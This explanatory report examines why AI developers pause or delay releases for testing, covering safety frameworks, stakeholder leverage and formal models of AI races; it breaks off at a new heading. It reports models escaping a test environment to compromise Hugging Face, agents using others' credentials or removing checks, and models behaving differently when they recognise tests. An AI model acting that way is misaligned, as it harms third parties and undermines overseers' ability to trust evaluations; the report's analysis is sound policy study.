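# Pressures that lead AI developers to halt or delay deployment for testing

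## What a pause for testing is and who can demand one

A developer pauses for testing when it halts or delays the training, internal use or release of an AI system to test the system or improve its safeguards. Most cases concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, because developers cannot fully predict what a new one will be able to do. For example, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments.

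Some developers decide on their own to pause for testing. Governments, owners, business partners and employees may also press for a pause, but their powers differ widely. An official's demand may have legal backing, while an engineer may have no leverage beyond quitting. Developers usually want to release early and keep their training runs going.

### Stopping points from pretraining to general release

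Training a frontier model starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from large amounts of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer can stop by idling those chips or using them for other work, and whoever supplies the chips can force it to stop. Testers can learn only a limited amount at this stage, because the model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to carry out tasks.

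A model practises tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards it for doing them well. Developers alternate between this training and tests until the results satisfy them, so the stage has many natural stopping points. OpenAI explained in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. In September 2026, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to justify continuing any frontier run of this type by first producing structured safety documentation.

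The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, whether or not it is ever released to the public. At OpenAI, employees may then give a model access to the wider internet, the company's chat channels and its code, which increases the risk, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policy. Outsiders know little about this stage at any company, so a developer could halt internal use for a month without their noticing.

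The developer then releases the model in stages, first to a small group and later to wider ones. Each expansion is a separate decision that the developer can delay. Even after general release, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

### Four events that go by the name of "pause"

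Reporters use "pause", "delay" and "slowdown" for four different events. In a training pause, the developer stops making a model more capable, while customers keep using earlier models. A postponed release moves the launch date, but training and internal use may continue unchanged. In a limited release, only selected users can use the model. A withdrawal takes a released model out of use, either by the developer's choice or on someone else's order.

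OpenAI paused in two different ways within about a week in September 2026. It paused training of its most advanced models, then postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Ending the training pause would not have released the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had already blurred this distinction in August by also describing the slower release of an earlier Astra model as a "pause in its development".

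OpenAI's rival Anthropic provides examples of the other two events, a model held back and a model withdrawn. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos, the first model it publicly judged too risky for general release, according to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. By August both companies were giving some models to selected partners first, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported. In June, US export controls took a leading Anthropic model off the market. White House officials had worried that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a concern the company had dismissed, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*.

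OpenAI's halt after a security incident in July 2026 fits none of the four labels. Its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Some of the halted jobs were evaluations, so a pause for testing can initially interrupt testing.

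### Safety frameworks

Developers often justify these decisions by citing a safety framework, a set of published rules that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. The rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),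 twelve companies had published one by December 2025, of which nine had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

The developer writes these rules and can change them. In February 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Karnofsky (2024) makes a case for letting companies revise in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, comparing the frameworks to early versions of a product, which a company tries out and improves, and arguing that waiting for mature risk management could take decades. But a developer that hasn't specified safeguards before a model reaches a threshold has to improvise them under pressure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that OpenAI classed Astra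 as having critical cyber capabilities before writing down which safeguards such a model needs.

### What testers look for, and why it can take weeks

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do, or do alone. The dangers METR found most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some of these tests need only a set of exam questions, but others need human participants. To learn how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, for example, testers have to recruit novices and watch them try. Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, because too little effort on their part makes the model look safer than it is.

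Tests of resistance to misuse check whether a determined user can still get forbidden help despite the safeguards. These include the model's training to refuse and misuse classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers. Testers attack the safeguards, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. The testers then have to attack again, because a fix in one place may leave or open a gap in another.

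Unauthorised actions are the hardest to test for. A model working as an agent might do something that nobody permitted, such as using another person's credentials or removing a check in its way. OpenAI has caught models doing both in adversarial tests. Such failures can be rare, which makes testing take longer. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tasks is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, and testers need about 30,000 tasks before that chance falls to 5 per cent. Computers can run short tasks in parallel, but an agent's task may last for days, and some failures appear only when staff use the model for ordinary work.

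Models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being judged heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. A model can therefore behave better or worse in a test than it does in real use, so testers have to check test results against observations of real work.

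Outside testers also need time to learn a developer's systems. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking only part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer with access like an employee's, take longer still. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described a plan for six people from the testing group Apollo Research to work inside OpenAI for four months, though he doubted that their access amounted to an employee's.

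### The parties and their levers

Only a government with a suitable law, or a parent company that controls the board, can order a halt. Anyone else who wants one has to make going ahead less attractive to the developer than waiting.

Governments are responsible for the safety of people who never chose to use the model. Much of the danger from a developer's system falls partly on its rivals and the public, so the developer alone has too little reason to prevent it. Governments can apply pressure through law, such as the export controls of June 2026, but officials also get a lot of cooperation just by asking. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with a federal review that was formally voluntary.

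A parent company owns or controls the developer, and it loses money and reputation if a release goes wrong. If the parent is a charity, it may also have a duty to put its mission before profit. Its influence comes from ownership, above all from the power to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has that power over the company, and its safety committee can halt releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain, however, doubted the committee's independence because every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

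Funders, such as grant-makers and government agencies, pay for research to benefit the public but don't own the developer. A harmful result would defeat the purpose of the grant and embarrass whoever approved it. A funder can press for a pause by attaching conditions to the money or withholding the next instalment. This probably works better on a university laboratory than on Anthropic, which had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus.

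An investor holds shares or convertible debt in the developer without controlling it. Investors fear an accident, lawsuit or government order that would wreck the value of their holdings, but they also want sales to grow, so they can press for a pause or against one. After the June withdrawal, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the government's power to shut a product down as a risk for anyone buying into Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised buyers to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow the company's products. Investors can exert influence through their votes and money, but their votes carry little weight at Anthropic, where a special class of share leaves the founders largely in charge.

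A cloud provider or other business partner gives a model computing power, access to customers and the use of its name, so it shares the blame if the model attacks a third party or leaks a client's data. The partner acts through its contract, and a provider entitled to suspend computing service can come close to ordering a halt. A partner that asks for more tests may also be protecting its own product. Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing, and it warned investors that the major cloud providers also compete with it with their own models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported.

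Insurers pay when someone wins damages against a developer they cover, and they have little past experience to help them price a rare and very large loss. They too can apply pressure through contracts, by raising the premium, adding an exclusion, or making cover depend on tests. The exposure is real, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people could sue over harm from its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted. But a developer willing to bear the loss itself can release without cover, unless a law or a customer requires cover.

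Staff often see a worrying result before anyone else. They also have to live with having built the system, and some took the job because the developer promised caution. They can go public or resign. OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns behind the September delay, according to the Associated Press. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused work in August. His claim is a guess, since Axios listed four recent departures among OpenAI's safety and ethics leaders but gave no reasons for them.

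### What developers want from an early release or an unbroken run

Revenue is the most obvious motive for releasing a model without delay. Anthropic's customers pay mostly by use, and many of its computing costs are fixed, so a finished model held back for testing earns nothing while the company keeps paying those costs.

Competitive position matters at least as much. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to competitors if it cannot hand more of its research to its own models. For a developer that thinks this way, stopping a training run delays both the current model and the next one, which the current model was going to help build. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, and estimated that its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

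Developers also want data from real use, and there is a safety argument for releasing a model to get it. Systems often perform worse in the world than in controlled tests, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", and developers use feedback after release to find and fix faults. A long delay before release may teach them little about how the public will use or abuse a model. However, this argument supports a staged release better than a general one, because a small group of users can reveal many of the same faults while exposing fewer people to them.

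### Kinds of evidence

Theorists have built formal models of developers in a race to work out when delay is worthwhile, but the answers depend on assumed values for risk and reward that nobody has measured. Experiments and surveys record what people choose or say they would choose, usually with little at stake. Legal and corporate documents show who holds a power, but not whether the holder would be willing to use it. Prospectuses have a further drawback, because companies planning to sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of.

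Case histories give the fullest picture of a dispute, but there are few of them, and most are of disputes that somebody chose to announce. Kolter described the committee's two formal requests for delay while testifying in a lawsuit. Measurements of how long halts lasted or how share prices moved are exact but hard to interpret. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's training pause, its postponed release and a White House meeting of AI executives all fell within about a week. Developers' own accounts come from people who saw the test results but also have an interest in defending their company.

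## Formal models: when delay pays and for whom

A formal model reduces a dispute to a few quantities and a rule for what each party wants, so readers can see which quantity determines whether a developer gains by waiting. The example below is invented and uses round figures, but the published models use much the same calculations.

### An invented example

A developer has finished a model and could spend one month testing it before release. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model has a fault that would do $50 billion of harm, and the test has a 50 per cent chance of catching that fault if it exists. On average, the test avoids $500 million of harm (0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion).

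The delay costs the developer $300 million. Rivals gain $260 million of this by winning its customers, so the developers as a group lose only $40 million. Leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, the test avoids more than twelve times as much harm as it costs.

If the developer would bear 10 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the test is worth $50 million to it but costs $300 million, so it releases at once. Any one of three pressures would reverse that decision.

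| Who decides, and under what pressure | Gain from testing | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bearing 10% of the harm | $50m | $300m | Release at once |
| Developer liable for 70% of the harm | $350m | $300m | Test |
| Developer under a rule that delays every rival too | $50m | $40m | Test |
| Investor with equal stakes in all the developers (before taking its share) | $50m | $40m | Test |

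Liability raises the developer's gain from testing, but in this example the developer must be liable for more than 60 per cent of the harm before it chooses to wait. The common rule instead lowers the cost of waiting, because customers have nowhere else to go. An investor with shares in every developer still sees customers leave the one that waits, but recovers most of the loss through the rivals they move to. With 5 per cent of every developer, the investor loses $15 million on the one that waits, makes $13 million on the rivals and gains $2.5 million from the harm avoided, for a net gain of $0.5 million. With 5 per cent of the waiting developer alone, it would have a net loss of $12.5 million.

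A small drop in the chance of a fault, from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, returns all three decisions to immediate release, even though the test still avoids about nine times as much harm as it costs the industry. The decision to test is much more robust when two pressures combine. A developer that is liable for 70 per cent of the harm and knows that its rivals must also wait will test even when the chance of a fault is only 0.25 per cent.

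### Races between developers

The example treats the $260 million as fixed, but in a race it depends on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model of this. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

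How much safety a team gives up depends on how badly it wants the others to lose. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is indifferent to who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that trims its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, worth *se*/μ per unit of safety, and adds a risk of disaster worth 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. Setting the two equal gives

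*s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20 per cent, and having only two teams cuts it to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability and a 42 per cent risk when everybody knows everyone's. The risk rises because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

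This model has no clock. Teams choose their safety once, and waiting can't teach them anything, so a pause for testing enters only as a higher *s*. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time and learning. Three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gives a constant share of its computing to research on capability. Safety research gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest. At any moment the rate at which a catastrophe may strike is

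λ(*t*) = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, *Ḟ* is its rate of increase, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of using a model with that capability. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both, and in Gan's calibration a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

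A pause in capability research ends the second danger immediately. The first, from the existing model, continues but falls as safety researchers learn more. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if what they learn reduces risk by more than the extra months of exposure add. If safety researchers learned nothing, slowing down would raise the total risk, and neither racing developers nor a regulator with power over all of them would have reason to do it.

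Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). The "value of a month" is the fall in *H* that one more month of delay would bring. When all three developers put half their computing into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent and the value of a month is 8.3 per cent. If all three delayed by one more month, *H* would fall by 0.083 and the probability would drop to about 73 per cent.

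A racing developer turns down that month of delay because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals' prospects, and it keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. It accepts a month of delay only if the month is worth at least 8.3 per cent. Ordinary impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that threshold, the shared hazard for 0.5, and the contest to lead the market for 7.5. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, any month worth more than 0.25 per cent is worthwhile, because one of the three developers will win the market however slowly they all go.

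| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer adopts the common rule's share alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule, limited to 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate developers, speed wins no market lead | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
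| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one developer has 27 per cent of the effect it would have if it bound every developer. Rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent, but this depends on how large the market prize is compared with what each developer keeps anyway. With a smaller prize, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. If every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk under racing falls only to 54 per cent, because developers have less to lose by racing in a safer environment. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety audits, not to slow the race.

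### How much of the haste comes from competition

Liability would address the shared hazard, while a common delay would remove the contest for the market, so it matters whether the hazard or the contest causes more of the haste. In Gan's model, the answer depends on which is addressed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction achieved under the common rule. If developers first have to count all of the danger that their own research creates, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 per cent of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed, including the advantage over its rivals. Averaged over the two orders, the contest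 accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction.

If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the three figures drop to 69, 20 and 44 per cent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause on average. Anyone using this model to choose between liability and a common delay must therefore first settle how dangerous AI is, which is what people disagree about most.

The other inputs are just as uncertain. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to whatever value makes them choose that share, which attributes to the contest all the haste that impatience and shared hazard do not explain. No value fits if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed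 risk is below about 12 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates did not assume a full-speed race. The 69 months therefore apply only to one scenario and shouldn't guide anyone's timetable. The finding that the common rule produces a lower risk than racing is more dependable, since it holds in every case that Gan tabulates.

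### Investors with stakes in several rivals

Gan's common rule is the research share that maximises the three developers' joint profit. A single owner of all three would choose it without any law, and so would an investor with an equal stake in each, if the investor could decide. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, that investor has no enmity and never gives up safety to help one developer beat another. Developers could move toward the same outcome by sharing the prize among themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' race model to study a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits.

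The argument gets stronger if the investor also owns things that the fault would damage. Suppose the investor in the invented example holds 5 per cent of every developer and 1 per cent of everything else at risk. Testing then saves it $7 million and costs it $2 million. This describes large pension funds better than venture capital firms whose money is mostly in AI.

The investor's support for testing weakens quickly when its stakes are unequal. In the example, the investor favours testing only if its stakes in the rivals are at least 96 per cent as large as its stake in the developer that waits. A stock index fund comes close to equal stakes, since it holds roughly the same fraction of every listed company, but it owns no part of an unlisted developer. If an unlisted developer picks up $60 million of the $260 million, the delay costs the investor's holdings $100 million against a gain of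 $50 million, and the investor, like everyone else, wants an immediate release.

Even an investor with the right holdings needs the power to influence decisions, and outside shareholders at Anthropic have few effective votes. An owner that asks several competitors to delay their products at the same time is also doing something that competition authorities exist to prevent. Gan suggests separating agreements about the pace of research and safety from agreements about prices or output, but does not show that exempting the first kind would be harmless. The joint-profit optimum also leaves out losses to the public, so a common owner might still wait for less time than the public would want. The argument gives a reason to expect broad funds to be less hostile to pauses than investors who have backed one developer, but it does not show that any fund has caused a pause.

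### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Rivals may slow down without a rule or a common owner if each fears a disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, slower than full speed. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

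The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single figure for how dangerous it is to race ahead from the threshold. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement keeps them both at the safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. In between, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. In one of the paper's illustrations, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader facing a rival determined to race will race too, because it earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.340 by slowing down.

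This assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. In practice, a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead that its rival can never fully recover. With the values from their illustration and a constant hazard of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 0.400, breaking it openly is worth 0.345, and breaking it without ever being detected is worth 0.417. A long enough lag therefore destroys the agreement. They conclude that developers themselves can gain by letting embedded evaluators report on unreleased models. When the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because even a secret lead isn't worth the risk.

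Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If neither can monitor the other well, they enter a war of attrition in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

This seems to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the two models differ in when competitors can act. In the older model, they choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can respond to each other throughout the race, so the prospect of being found out deters recklessness. Disclosure is more likely to help while developers still have time to change course, and it could do harm in the final weeks before a launch that each believes will decide who wins the market.

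### Releasing to defenders first

A developer can delay a release for some users and not others. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider an AI model that is good at finding software flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. Defenders need more time after finding a flaw because they must write a repair, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks for full coverage. An attacker needs only a working attack. The developer chooses how many weeks of early access to give defenders.

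Giving both sides a better model at the same time does little for defenders. In the simulations, as the shared model improves from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per weekly round and defenders' losses barely change. Withholding the model from everyone also leaves the two sides equal, but with older tools. Defenders gain when they have the new model and attackers still have the previous one. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start with two flaws to repair is 24 weeks, which lowers attacks to 0.27 per round. With a single flaw, the best head start is typically 12 weeks.

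A head start of some length beat the alternatives in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations when Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the skill estimates. But those estimates came from a language model playing five security experts, and the researchers picked the figure for the loss from delay themselves. They also assume that the developer counts all of the defenders' losses as its own. Waiting 24 weeks loses the developer 1.2 units and saves defenders 3.48. A developer that counted only a tenth of those savings, like the one in the invented example, would gain only 0.35 in return for the 1.2 it lost, so it would refuse to wait that long. The researchers acknowledge that a developer's preferred window can be shorter than the best one for society.

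It also assumes that attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption in a formal analysis of whether to publish a model's weights. Skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes, such as a foreign model or access bought through a middleman, and each finds one after a random time. If attackers find one sooner, withholding the weights delays defenders longer than attackers. In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43.

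A head start is useful only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is now the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes and τ the length of the head start in years. With the baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a head start of 24 weeks succeeds about 58 per cent of the time, and even an endless one succeeds only 72 per cent of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers quick (4), a whole year succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Lengthening a head start therefore helps much less than speeding up repairs.

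Withholding a model stops opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute, while publishing it gives them nearly the full capability. Commey finds that permanent control is best when such attackers are numerous and skilled ones find substitutes slowly. As skilled attackers get faster, the case for publishing weights with safeguards gets stronger, provided that many defenders can use the model. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent and permanent control in 18 per cent. But the share for permanent control ranged from 8 to 32 per cent depending on how widely the inputs could vary, so these percentages are weak evidence of which policy is right.

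There is some evidence that restrictions can block defenders. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack. The models refused because their safeguards classed the material as offensive cyber activity, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This is one case, and nobody has measured how often it happens. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that in its cyber evaluations, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week head start falls within that range, but Commey points out that a gap between release dates doesn't show how long a particular attacker needs.

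### Waiting to learn about harms

Some harms come to light only after years, whatever tests a developer runs. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have already adopted the technology will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the current believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would then occur, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). Starting from 50 per cent, with λ at 10 per cent a year, ten years without a disaster lower μ to 27 per cent. Partly because people learn so slowly by waiting, Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path starts with few sectors and speeds up only once people are fairly sure that there will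 be no disaster.

In this model, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when output is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little output compared with what comes later. Private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct that. A government that cannot set taxes by sector could still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

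In this model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues instead that many harms appear only in use. If so, a society that waits learns nothing about them. Suppose that full adoption for one period brings a benefit of 1, causes damage of 3 if the technology is harmful, and reveals whether it is harmful. People can then give it up, and they value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 33 per cent. Learning raises that limit to 49 per cent, because people can keep the technology if it proves safe and drop it if it doesn't.

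Gans finds that the case for hurrying weakens when adoption is hard to reverse, and much of the argument for caution then holds. A planner may do best to adopt a little, watch the results, and expand later. For AI developers, releasing a hosted model is roughly the reversible case, and publishing weights is the hard-to-reverse one. A staged release suits a hosted model, but developers who pause before publishing weights have to find problems before release, using whatever tests are available.

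### Known harm, rational firms and tests that work

All these calculations need an estimate of the harm. A government that cannot make one might prefer liability to a compulsory delay, because a court can look at what actually happened. In a separate working paper, Gans found that liability after the fact does better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. But liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If the developer in the invented example is worth $10 billion, that is the most it can lose, even if it is liable for 70 per cent of a $50 billion disaster. Testing would then save it $100 million in expected damages but cost $300 million, so it releases at once. For the largest harms, a compulsory delay may be the only one of the two that works.

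The models also assume that each developer is a single decision-maker seeking profit. People in a race may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players reacted to their opponent's previous behaviour and took more risks when they were behind. Real developers also have staff and directors who care about harm to strangers. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that count some of the public's losses would find it easier to slow down, so their results probably understate how much restraint is possible. Profit can also be a reason to delay release. Commey observes that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent, so a developer may withhold a model for longer than the public interest requires and present the delay as caution.

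The case for pausing to test depends most on the test working. In the invented example, liability for 70 per cent of the harm no longer makes testing worthwhile for the developer if the test catches fewer than 43 per cent of faults, and a common delay no longer does so below 40 per cent. If the test also fails one sound model in five, and each false alarm adds another month of delay, the expected cost of testing rises to about $359 million and the liable developer releases at once. Models that can detect when they are being tested make both missed faults and false alarms harder to rule out.

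A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a test of this quality finds nothing in a month, the chance of a fault falls only from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. A second month would avoid about $250 million of harm, half as much as the first. The liable developer would stop there, and so would one whose rivals must wait as well. If all of the harm is weighed against the industry's cost of $40 million a month, four months of testing would be worthwhile. Even this calculation treats each month's test as independent of the last, but a test that missed a fault once will often miss it again for the same reason.

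## Experiments, surveys and open letters

The formal models assume that rivals weigh risk against reward correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to race and studied how they actually behaved. Surveys and open letters are evidence of what experts fear and what AI companies' employees will ask for in public.

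### A race for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company racing a rival to "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

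Only a player who won or tied the race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. For example, under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20 per cent risk.

These rules make Unsafe tempting even when it is dangerous. Every Unsafe choice adds the same half step, so the player who chooses Unsafe more often always wins. Two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 units from a nine-round game. If one of them switched to Unsafe once under the 90 per cent maximum, that player would win outright at a 10 per cent risk and could expect 99 units. If both chose Unsafe every time, each could expect only 7 units.

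| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected units each if both always choose Unsafe (59 if both always choose Safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players chose it equally often. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices in the race, but it did not. They measured that appetite by having each player pick one of six coin-toss gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

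The researchers added the 10 per cent version only after seeing how players behaved in the other two. Players in it chose Unsafe more often, as one would expect. One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the table of averages and the regressions confirm it. However, the researchers ran the three versions at different times, with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Once the regressions adjust for sex, age, nationality and appetite for risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

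### How players responded to their rivals

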